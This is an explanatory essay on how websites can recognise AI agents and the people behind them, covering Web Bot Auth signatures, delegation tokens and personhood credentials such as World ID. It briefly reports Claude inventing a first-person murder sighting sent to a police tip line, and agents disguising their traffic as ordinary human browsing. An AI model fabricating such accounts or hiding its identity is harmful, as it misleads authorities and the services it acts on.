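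A law like California's would not have covered the false murder tip, because the tip had nothing to do with sales or votes. The requirement of intent would be another obstacle. The form received a first-person account of something nobody saw, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have meant to deceive the police. Anthropic's explanation, as Novaknown quotes it, is that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content".

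Many agents don't identify themselves as AI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, published in February 2026) covers 30 prominent agents and reports no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of them. Seven agents had published stable internet addresses and *user-agent strings*, the text a browser or program sends to identify itself, so that websites could recognise their traffic. Six used strings resembling the ordinary Chrome browser's, together with home or local internet addresses, which made their requests look like a person's.

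The index relied on what developers had published, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation describes. Products have also changed since. But a user-agent string is a line of text that any program can copy, and an agent working inside the customer's browser may send the same cookies and device signals as the customer. Loosemore therefore advises services to prepare both for agents that declare themselves and for agents they can't tell from people.

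## Marking the agent: signed requests and delegated authority

Any program can copy another program's user-agent string, so a hotel that wants to recognise an agent needs a mark that other programs can't copy. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud servers, where the same address may serve a different company next week. Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in 2025, uses a digital signature instead. Cloudflare sits between many websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks, so it sees agent traffic and has a business interest in sorting it.

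### One signed request

Suppose the displaced resident's booking agent runs on its operator's servers, and the operator owns the domain booking-agent.example. To reserve a room, the agent sends the hotel's website a request like this one, with the long codes shortened:

```
POST /reservations HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://booking-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
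                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796468400;expires=1796468460;
                 keyid="q7Rt...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:kX9v...:

room=standard&nights=3
```

The top two lines and the booking details at the bottom are what any browser would send. Web Bot Auth adds the three header fields in between. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current draft of the protocol, describe how they work:

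1. The operator creates a key pair in advance. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software lists in `Signature-Input` what it will sign. Here that is the method (POST), the hotel's domain, the page and the `Signature-Agent` line. It adds the key's ID and two times, counted in seconds since 1970, which make this signature valid for one minute.
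3. It signs all of this with the private key and puts the result in `Signature`.
4. The hotel's server, or a company such as Cloudflare in front of it, reads the domain in `Signature-Agent` and fetches the directory from there. It keeps a copy for later requests.
5. It finds the key with the matching ID, checks the signature and the expiry time, and decides how to treat the request.

An impostor can write "booking-agent.example" in the header but can't produce a signature that matches the keys on that domain. The hotel's software has to look up the domain and the key together. If it kept all keys in one list and searched by ID alone, an impostor could publish a key on its own site, get it onto the list, and sign with it under the booking agent's name. The booking agent's operator couldn't stop this by changing its keys, because the hotel's software wouldn't be checking the operator's directory.

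The expiry time limits how long someone who has copied a signed request can resend it. Meunier and Major recommend at most 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, since it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* reproduces a request from OpenAI's agent, signed on 1 August 2025, that was valid for an hour.

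The signature protects only the parts of the request it covers. The draft requires only the site's domain and the `Signature-Agent` line, and a signature over just those two would work for any page on the hotel's site until it expired. The example's signature works only for the reservations page, but it doesn't cover the booking details, so someone who read the request could resend it within the minute with `nights=30`. The agent can prevent this by adding a hash of the details and signing that too. The draft makes the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch a page and have no details to protect.

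### What the hotel learns

After a successful check, the hotel knows that somebody with a key published at booking-agent.example signed this request recently. It can log the visit under that name, limit how many requests the agent makes, or block the agent. Because the name is the web address where the keys are published, the operator can replace its keys and keep the same name.

The hotel still doesn't know who the agent is acting for, what that person allowed, or whether the agent will pay. It doesn't even know whether booking-agent.example is a reputable company. C2PA has a list of trusted certificate authorities, but Web Bot Auth has nothing similar, so a fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. The signature becomes useful once the hotel has some experience with the domain, or once someone the hotel trusts has vetted the operator.

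Web Bot Auth labels a machine with a digital signature, the same tool that cameras use to certify a photograph. The signature is meant to benefit the operator who uses it, whereas the person who posts the generated flood picture gains by removing its watermark. The booking agent's operator gains by keeping the signature, provided the hotel admits agents it recognises and turns away or slows down the others. If the hotel wants no agents at all, the signature only makes the agent easier to block, and the operator has the same reason to leave it off as the person with the flood picture.

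### Who signs

Meunier (2025) announced the first drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The dates in this table come from Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, except the last:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | Cloudflare publishes the proposal |
| 1 July 2025 | Cloudflare accepts signatures in its programme for verified bots |
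| October 2025 | Visa and Mastercard build payment schemes on the same foundation |
| 4 May 2026 | Google publishes instructions for checking its agent's signatures |
| 1 September 2026 | An IETF working group adopts the protocol as its own draft |
| About 12 October 2026 | Meta begins signing some requests |

Cloudflare originally verified bots whose owner decides what they fetch, such as a search engine's crawler. In August 2025 it added a separate category for "signed agents" that follow the instructions of many different users, as described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*.

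OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, on which other companies run agents, also signs requests, but it uses one key for all customers. A hotel that blocks that key because of one badly behaved agent also blocks every other customer's agents. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

Google calls its signing experimental and signs only a subset of its agent's requests. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as extra evidence. A site that rejected all unsigned requests labelled as coming from Google's agent would therefore reject some genuine ones.

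Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*, reports that Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed signatures on requests from Meta's personal agent, Muse, and from one of Meta's crawlers. Muse had not previously identified itself to websites, and Meta has not announced the change. Segura saw "a relatively small number" of signed requests and gave no percentage.

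Nobody seems to have published the share of all agent traffic that is signed, but data from the security company HUMAN gives a rough upper limit. Muse sent 59% of the agent requests HUMAN saw in October, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026). If every other agent signed all its requests, the signed share would be 41% plus the few that Muse signs. The true share is probably well below that, since Google signs only some requests and other agents sign none. Meta could raise the share sharply by signing everything Muse sends.

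About 85% of the requests in HUMAN's figures went to product and search pages, where misidentifying an agent does limited harm. Agents are also reaching riskier pages. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome found Muse on sensitive online forms and measured a 41.5% rise in agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026.

### What the principal allowed

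The hotel needs a *delegation token* to tell whether the resident agreed to a $900 suite, because a signature from booking-agent.example doesn't show that. A delegation token is a signed statement of what an agent may do for somebody, within what limits, and until when.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". One token identifies the resident, another describes the agent, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and records the limits on what the agent may do. The hotel or an investigator can then compare a booking for the suite with what the resident approved.

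Authority can pass to a subagent in much the same way. The booking agent might attach a second, narrower token to the first. Before it accepts the reservation, the hotel's software would check that:

- an issuer the hotel trusts signed the first token
- the booking agent signed the second
- the second token allows nothing that the first does not
- neither token has expired
- the subagent signed the request with the key named in the second token

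The last check protects against a thief who has copied the tokens but doesn't have the subagent's private key. Alternatively, the booking agent can ask the original issuer for a narrower token. The issuer then has a record of every handover, which helps investigators, but it also learns more about what the resident is doing.

Web Bot Auth leaves all this to other standards, even though a request can carry several signatures. In Meunier and Major's example, Alice's agent uses another company's remote browser to fetch a page. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. The website can confirm that the browser passed on a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

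Some limits are hard to enforce even with a perfect chain of tokens. Suppose the booking agent sends one subagent to look for hotels and another to look for apartments, and lets each spend $400. Neither token exceeds the resident's limit, but together the subagents could spend $800. The agent could limit each to $200, but then neither could book a room for $350. The alternative is for someone who sees every payment to keep a running total.

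A bank or card network can do that. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent send a shop signed details about the customer and the payment, while Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token issued for a particular agent. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank have since completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands. Cloudflare is moving into the same business. *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* (Manic, 2026) reports that the company announced wallets for agents, with an optional identity, in August 2026. *Cloudflare's new plan for AI agents* (Gupta, 2026) describes the accompanying payment limits. A wallet that holds $400 can't pay for a $900 hotel suite, even if the hotel doesn't recognise delegation tokens.

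South and colleagues suggest translating a person's ordinary language into structured permissions that someone can review. This is easy for "no more than $400" but harder for instructions that don't reduce to a number, such as "somewhere quiet, near my sister", which the hotel couldn't check even if they were translated.

In November 2026, engineers discussed how to trace such chains at IETF 127, a standards meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, the meeting included an exploratory session called AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability). In another session, participants pointed to an old ambiguity in OAuth, whose client identifiers don't always distinguish a program from one running copy of it. A token could therefore prove that the resident had authorised the booking program without showing which of its thousand running copies had reserved the suite.

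In *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take proposals to standards bodies. Rijo (2026) notes in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare did not name the coalition's members.

### What the hotel learns about the resident

By itself, Web Bot Auth reveals little about an agent's user. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a person, so the resident's requests carry the same signature as those of the operator's other customers. This protects the resident, but if one Muse user keeps making fraudulent bookings, the hotel must either block Muse and lose all its honest users or put up with the fraud.

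Cloudflare's answer is the *Hashed User ID*. When someone logs in to a site, Cloudflare computes a hash from the username, which the site can use to block that one account, whichever agent or browser it uses. The IDs are specific to each domain, so the resident has different IDs at the hotel and the airline, and the two companies can't match their customers by comparing IDs.

The ID is still a pseudonym linked to a history. Cloudflare's *Account abuse protection* describes how a site can review one user's logins, internet addresses, locations, devices and browsers. The hotel has its own list of usernames, so it can probably work out whose history it is reading. Cloudflare handles usernames from many sites, and users have to trust it not to link their usernames across sites. The method also needs a login, so it doesn't help the hotel with guests who book without an account.

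Delegation tokens could reveal much more. A hotel that sees a $400 limit has an incentive to quote $400, which is a reason to let the wallet enforce the budget without disclosing it. Tokens could also make it easier to link one person's agents across sites, as Flanagan fears. If the resident's tokens carried the same identifier everywhere, someone could connect a search for affordable housing with an illness and a plan to retire.

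Tokens could use a different pseudonym for each service, as Hashed User IDs do. But if a subagent causes harm, investigators need to follow the chain from the hotel through two companies to the resident, and the pseudonyms are supposed to hide that link. Each company could keep only the record that connects its own customer to the next company, and disclose it under a court order. No company would then hold the whole chain, but anyone able to compel all of them could still trace the resident.

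### Stolen keys and agents in the user's own browser

If a thief copies the booking agent's private key, the operator can only delete the matching public key from its directory and publish a new one. Web Bot Auth gives the operator no way to tell websites that a key is no longer valid. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy of the directory for a day. If the hotel fetched the directory at 9 a.m. and the thief copied the key at 10, the hotel might accept the thief's requests until 9 the next morning. A one-minute expiry would stop someone who had copied a single signature, but a thief with the key can sign new requests.

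An agent is harder to mark when it runs in the customer's own browser, where its visits look like the customer's. Its developer could build a signing key into the software, but then every customer would have a copy, and a dishonest one could extract it and sign anything. Camera makers face the same problem and use protected hardware. Cloudflare's November paper deals mainly with agents hosted on remote servers and treats local ones separately.

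Amazon and Perplexity are in court over an agent of this kind, Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of disguising the agent's visits as ordinary Chrome browsing. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer has the same permissions as the customer and needn't identify itself. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts, reasoning that the company had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

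A delegation token could prove that the customer had sent Comet to buy a kettle, which Amazon doesn't seriously contest, but it wouldn't settle this dispute because it couldn't supply Amazon's consent. Signing would also go against Perplexity's interest while Amazon wants Comet gone, because Amazon could then block it with a single rule. Perplexity has a fair point that a shop may want to keep out agents because they compare prices and ignore advertisements. But a site also needs to know which software is misbehaving in its customers' accounts, and it can't find out when the software's requests look like the customer's own. A rule requiring agents to identify themselves would be easier to defend if it also limited a dominant shop's reasons for refusing them.

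### Gatekeepers and agents that never sign

Any website can check signatures without asking Cloudflare, because agent operators publish their keys on their own domains. But most sites leave the check to a company that handles their incoming traffic, and Cloudflare requires operators to register their key directory before it counts their traffic as verified. Agent Community objects that this lets Cloudflare decide which agents get in. The objection applies to Cloudflare's service more than to the protocol, but that distinction would matter little to a new agent company if most of the sites it needed used Cloudflare's default settings. Cloudflare has published a format for lists of approved signers, which others can use to compile rival lists, though these will weaken Cloudflare's position only if websites adopt them.

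PACT, a proposal from June 2026, raises a similar concern. It would let a visitor show a site that its traffic is welcome without revealing who the user is. TechSpot (2026) compares it to a reusable CAPTCHA result that protects privacy, but Search Engine Journal points out that it would give Cloudflare more control over the infrastructure agents depend on.

Agents currently lose little by not signing their requests, because their operators don't need to prove their identity to sites that admit every bot. DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

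Sites can't turn away all unsigned visitors either, because people's browsers don't sign. Suppose agents make 50 of every 100 visits to the hotel's site and sign 41% of those 50, the upper limit from HUMAN's figures. About 30 of the roughly 80 unsigned visits would then come from agents and the other 50 from people. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is human, automated or hiding something.

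Loosemore's proposal to limit consequential actions, whoever sends them, is the best reply to all these gaps. Cloudflare itself argues that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans", and that sites should look at what a visitor does. The hotel could hold a room for ten minutes until the guest confirms it, cap the number of unpaid rooms per card, and make every booking refundable for an hour. These rules would stop the subagent that reserves every room, whether or not it signs its requests, and would also help a person who clicked on the wrong month. The police could require a conversation with the witness before sending anyone to act on an online tip.

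Such limits have drawbacks. Confirmations annoy customers, and many people use an agent to avoid them. An emailed confirmation also fails if the agent can read the resident's inbox and click on the link, so the hotel would need a channel that the agent can't use. A cap of two unpaid rooms per customer restrains an honest guest and a confused agent, but someone who can open a thousand accounts can still reserve two thousand rooms.

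## Certifying the human: credentials that prove personhood

A hotel that limits how many rooms each customer can hold without paying needs to count its customers. It can't rely on AI agents being labelled, because an operator who wants to evade the limit will leave the label off. It could instead require each account to have a credential proving that a real person is behind it. If each person is issued only one credential, someone running a thousand agents can't easily get a thousand of them.

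Websites have long tried to recognise people by their abilities, for instance with CAPTCHAs, puzzles in which visitors read distorted letters. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue that such tests are failing. AI can solve many of the puzzles, harder ones shut out people too, and bot operators can pay human workers a fraction of a cent to solve each one. Their alternative relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or to break modern cryptography. A person proves once, with offline evidence, that they exist, and from then on uses a cryptographic credential.

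### One per person, and no trail

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. First, the issuer gives at most one to each person. Second, nobody can track the holder across services. The issuer can't see where people use their credentials, and two services can't discover that they share a customer, even if they and the issuer pool their records.

To enforce the limit, an issuer can check a document such as a passport, measure part of the body such as the iris, or ask existing members to vouch for new ones. Vouching is good evidence that someone exists, but a person with two separate circles of friends might enrol twice. Credentials also have to expire, or holders have to prove periodically that they are still the person who enrolled, so that stolen and sold credentials don't stay in use.

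The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that someone who objects to iris scans can use a passport instead. A determined person might then hold three credentials. Adler and colleagues accept this because someone with three identities can do far less damage than someone with a hundred.

### Checking a credential without learning whose it is

Suppose each person's phone creates a key pair, and the issuer adds the public key to a published list after checking the person. The phone could prove that its owner is on the list by signing with the private key. But every site would see the same public key and could link the owner's visits, just as anyone can link pictures from a camera that always signs with one key.

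A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the site that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is "I hold a private key that matches some public key on the list". A slow but simple version works like this:

1. The phone makes a disguised copy of the list. It scrambles every key in the same secret way and shuffles the order.
2. The site flips a coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, the phone reveals how it made the copy, and the site checks it against the issuer's list. If it lands tails, the phone shows that it can unlock one of the disguised keys.
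4. They repeat this with a fresh copy each time.

The site never gets both answers about the same copy, so it can't trace the unlocked key back to the list. A cheater with no valid key can make an honest copy, which fails on tails, or a false copy containing a key of their own, which fails on heads. Their chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Practical systems compress the exchange into a single message.

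The hotel also needs to know whether this person already has an account. The phone therefore computes a *nullifier*, a pseudonym that depends on the phone's secret and the name of the site:

pseudonym = *H*(secret, site)

*H* is a one-way function, such as a hash. The zero-knowledge proof also shows that the secret belongs to a key on the list. The hotel sees the same pseudonym on every visit, so it can count that person's rooms. The airline sees a different pseudonym, and neither company can work out the secret from the pseudonym it sees.

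A *blind signature* hides the link at an earlier stage, when the issuer signs. The phone picks a random token *m* and disguises it with a random number *r* before sending it to the issuer. With RSA, a common signature method, the issuer has a public exponent *e* and a private one *d*, and (leaving out the modulus) it computes:

(*m* · *r*^*e*)^*d* = *m*^*d* · *r*

The phone divides by *r* and is left with *m*^*d*, an ordinary signature on *m*. The issuer knows it gave this person one token, but it never saw the token and can't recognise it later. The site checks the signature and refuses any token that somebody has already used.

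### Device tokens and government wallets

Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, use blind signatures to let people skip CAPTCHAs. Apple confirms that a request comes from a genuine device, a company such as Cloudflare signs a token without seeing its contents, and the website accepts the token. This protects privacy well, but the token certifies a device rather than a person. Someone with 500 phones counts 500 times, and software that controls a genuine phone can use that phone's tokens.

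Governments could issue stronger credentials because they already keep records of who exists. A 2024 EU law requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Adler and colleagues count the EU wallets and British Columbia's Person Credential among the projects closest to their own. But a digital ID doesn't automatically meet their second requirement. Estonia's card, for example, lets people sign contracts online and isn't designed to hide which cardholder signed. Developers have also built prototypes that turn an existing identity document into an anonymous credential, so a government might not have to issue anything new.

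### World's iris scans

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest system built specifically to prove personhood, and was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People look into the Orb, a sphere that photographs their faces and irises, and receive a World ID if they have not enrolled before.

World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) put the number of verified people at about 17.9 million in April 2026, or roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Larger figures usually include people who have never been scanned by World's Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that only 12.35 million of the 26.1 million IDs World claimed in April 2025 belonged to verified people. Biometric Update's *Tools for Humanity* reported nearly 40 million app users in January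 2026 but just over 17 million verified humans.

According to Axios, companies that accept World ID choose how much verification to require, so "verified with World ID" can mean different things on different sites. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app handles three types of proof, including "Proof of Human", which still requires an Orb.

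In October 2026 World began offering its check to Zoom's business customers. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the check compares the Orb's picture of a face, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, but an employer can extend that to 30 days, by the end of which it may be weak evidence of who is using the account. A fraudster could also get the badge with their own World ID. The badge shows that a face belongs to a real person, but a worker about to transfer $25 million needs to know whether that person is the finance director.

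Regulators have objected mainly to how World recruits people and how much it collects:

| Place | Date | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | May 2024 | The privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning and called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive" |
| Kenya | May 2025 | The High Court ordered World to delete biometric data because it had induced consent with cryptocurrency |
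| Philippines | October 2025 | The National Privacy Commission issued a cease-and-desist order, finding that the tokens made consent invalid |

Torpey also lists actions by authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia, and Fortune (2025) reports investigations in Germany and Argentina. Some governments had lifted earlier restrictions by the time Adler and colleagues wrote.

World's developer, Tools for Humanity, told Fortune that it stores no personal or biometric data and that the verification information stays on the user's phone. This reasonably addresses the fear of a leaked database, but not the Kenyan and Philippine finding that people agreed because they were paid. The Defiant's *World Enters 'Phase 3,' Extends Proof of Human to AI Agents* reports that World is now winding down its use of tokens to drive growth and wants businesses to pay for verification. This removes the inducement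 of free tokens but may add pressure from employers, since World offers to put Orbs in its clients' offices. An employee may find it harder to refuse an employer than to turn down free cryptocurrency.

### Agents that carry a person's credential

An agent can't hold a personhood credential in its own right, because the rule of one credential per person has no equivalent for agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that operators can copy an agent at almost no cost, and that no current standard guarantees that two agents are distinct. But an agent can carry proof that a person stands behind it.

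World launched the AgentKit toolkit in March 2026. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent, which can then show that it acts for a unique human without revealing which one. In a demonstration, agents bought 500 hats from an online shop that allowed one per verified human. Creating extra agents did not get anyone extra hats, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. The search company Exa uses the same method to count free trials. According to Exa's *What is AgentKit?*, two agents with the same World ID share one counter.

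AgentKit's makers told DL News that payment alone can't enforce limits per person, because agents with money can buy up every ticket to a concert. They are right about scarce goods. Delegation tokens record what a principal allowed an agent to do, whereas AgentKit's proof lets a shop count the principals behind the agents.

Exa counts people by an anonymous ID that it looks up in a shared registry. If several services look up the same ID, they can link one person's agents to each other. The 2024 design was meant to prevent this linking, and Flanagan, who co-authored it, fears that agent identifiers could allow it.

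Other companies instead tie individual actions to a person. Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools that check whether a human approved what an AI system did. Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reports that the company Token has introduced fingerprint authentication for AI agents. A fingerprint taken just before a payment is better evidence that a person approved it than a credential issued last year, although the person may still approve the payment without reading it.

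### A credential that its holder rents out

Suppose a site allows ten accounts per credential, and someone rents 100 credentials for $20 each. The renter gets 1,000 accounts for $2,000. A stricter site makes each account dearer:

| Accounts allowed per credential | Accounts from 100 rented credentials | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $20.00 |
| 3 | 300 | $6.67 |
| 10 | 1,000 | $2.00 |

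All 1,000 accounts may belong to bots even though every credential was genuine, because the proof shows only that a real person enrolled at some point. If the site accepts three issuers and each lender has a credential from each one, the same 100 people can supply 3,000 accounts.

The limit is far more effective against abuse that needs a huge number of credentials. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to the US Federal Communications Commission about its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. If the commission had accepted one comment per credential, the senders would have needed nearly 18 million people to lend them credentials, about as many as World has ever verified. At the hotel, someone with 100 rented credentials could hold 200 unpaid rooms, compared with 2,000 for someone with a thousand free accounts, but 200 would still be enough to fill the hotel.

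Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service sets no limit on credential use, with people verifying accounts for bots all day as they now solve CAPTCHAs. Limits make borrowed credentials more expensive because each holder has few uses to sell, and a holder who is banned may lose their own access. The risk of a ban deters people who want to use the site themselves, but someone with no interest in American hotels or dating sites loses nothing by renting out their access to them. Regular face checks would raise the price by requiring the lender to take part each time, but they wouldn't stop a willing lender.

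How much a ban achieves depends on a choice about privacy. If all ten accounts share one pseudonym, the site can close them together, but its operators can also see that one person owns them. The phone could instead compute a separate pseudonym for each account by including a number from 1 to 10 in the formula. This would let an activist keep a political account separate from a personal one, but a spammer would lose only one account per ban.

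### A credential that its holder gives to an agent

If the displaced resident's booking agent presents the resident's credential, the hotel has no reason to object. It wanted to limit rooms per person, and that limit holds whether a human or a program fills in the form.

A dating site is in a worse position. Its members want to talk to a human, but a verified member can let an agent use the account to chat with strangers. Adler and colleagues concede this and suggest that the site watch for telltale behaviour, such as an account that is active at all hours. But credentials were supposed to replace that kind of test. Their better argument is that a swindler with one profile will deceive fewer people than a swindler with hundreds.

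Requiring a personhood credential would help the police tip line a little. Claude had no credential when it invented its sighting in Philadelphia, so the requirement would have stopped that tip. It would not have stopped the same tip from an agent whose owner had delegated a credential to it, and it might have deterred a frightened witness who didn't believe the credential was anonymous.

### A person who can't get a credential

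Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures that Adler and colleagues cite, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Refugees may lose their papers or be unable to renew them. World's method requires no papers, but it works only where people can reach an Orb and the government permits scanning. A site that accepted only Orb verification would exclude more than 99% of people.

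People without a credential attract more suspicion as others acquire one, as do photographers without a signing camera. Adler and colleagues apply the same disclosure argument to AI agents, reasoning that those with trustworthy principals will volunteer proof, so an agent without it will look untrustworthy. This inference fails as long as hardly anyone can get the proof.

They recommend that services accept several kinds of credential, provide a fallback, and preferably require a credential only for extra features, not for basic access. Each of these measures loosens the limit somewhat. Accepting three issuers helps people whom one issuer would exclude, but it also lets someone who holds all three credentials sell the use of three instead of one. They suggest choosing issuers with few members in common, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents. This works better for governments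 than for global companies.

### Issuers and anonymous speech

An issuer decides who counts as a person on every site that relies on it. It could refuse dissidents, or secretly issue itself a million credentials and flood a public consultation. Because the credentials are unlinkable, the sites would struggle to notice that one party controlled them all. Adler and colleagues propose outside audits, published code and competing issuers. Auditors could at least compare the number of credentials with the number of documents or scans behind them, but users would have to trust the auditors.

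Critics of World also point to a conflict of interest. Torpey notes that Altman's OpenAI makes fake video easier to produce while World sells a way for people to prove they aren't fake. Snow (2026), in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*, observes that a company founded to protect people from bots now helps bots "borrow a person's humanity". The 2024 paper has ties to both companies, since several of its authors worked at OpenAI and a Tools for Humanity employee contributed ideas. It discloses this and states that it endorses no particular system. The conflict is a good reason not to depend on one issuer, but it doesn't affect the case for credentials from a passport office.

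Credentials could also discourage anonymous speech. People who don't trust the mathematics may keep quiet, and readers may dismiss anyone who posts without a badge. Someone a site had wrongly banned also couldn't simply open another account. Adler and colleagues reply that the likely alternative is worse. As AI accounts multiply, sites may demand a passport photo from everyone, which would destroy anonymity, and AI can increasingly fake such photos.

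This reply is persuasive for a bank or marketplace that already asks for identity documents, because a personhood credential would reveal less than those documents do. It is weaker for a forum where people can currently post without any check, because the credential would add a barrier. The forum's owners would first have to show that bots were doing enough harm to justify it.

### Suspending someone without knowing who they are

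If a credential holder's agent reserves every room in the hotel, the hotel can block the holder's pseudonym, and the holder can't get back in with a new agent or email address. The hotel can impose this penalty without knowing the holder's name, but it can't send the holder a bill. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that suing a principal requires identifying them, "which a PHC [personhood credential] alone does not achieve."

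A court order wouldn't help either, because the hotel has only a pseudonym and a well-designed issuer has no record connecting that pseudonym to a person. If the holder had rented the credential to a stranger for $20, even the holder's confession wouldn't identify who used it.

*How to Count AIs* takes the opposite approach. It proposes that agents act through legal entities called A-corps, with a public registry where a bank could check an agent's credential and trace its owner, much as banks now look up companies. The hotel could then find someone to sue, but anyone with access to the ownership records could also find out whose agent had searched for a cancer clinic.

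An issuer could try to offer both by sealing each holder's identity inside the credential for a court to open. That would break the rule that nobody can trace a holder even if the issuer and services cooperate, and a government could use the same power to identify dissidents as well as fraudsters. The hotel can instead require a payment card before it holds a room. A forum that promises anonymity can't ask for one, so when a verified member posts a death threat, the credential lets the forum ban the author but doesn't help the police find them.
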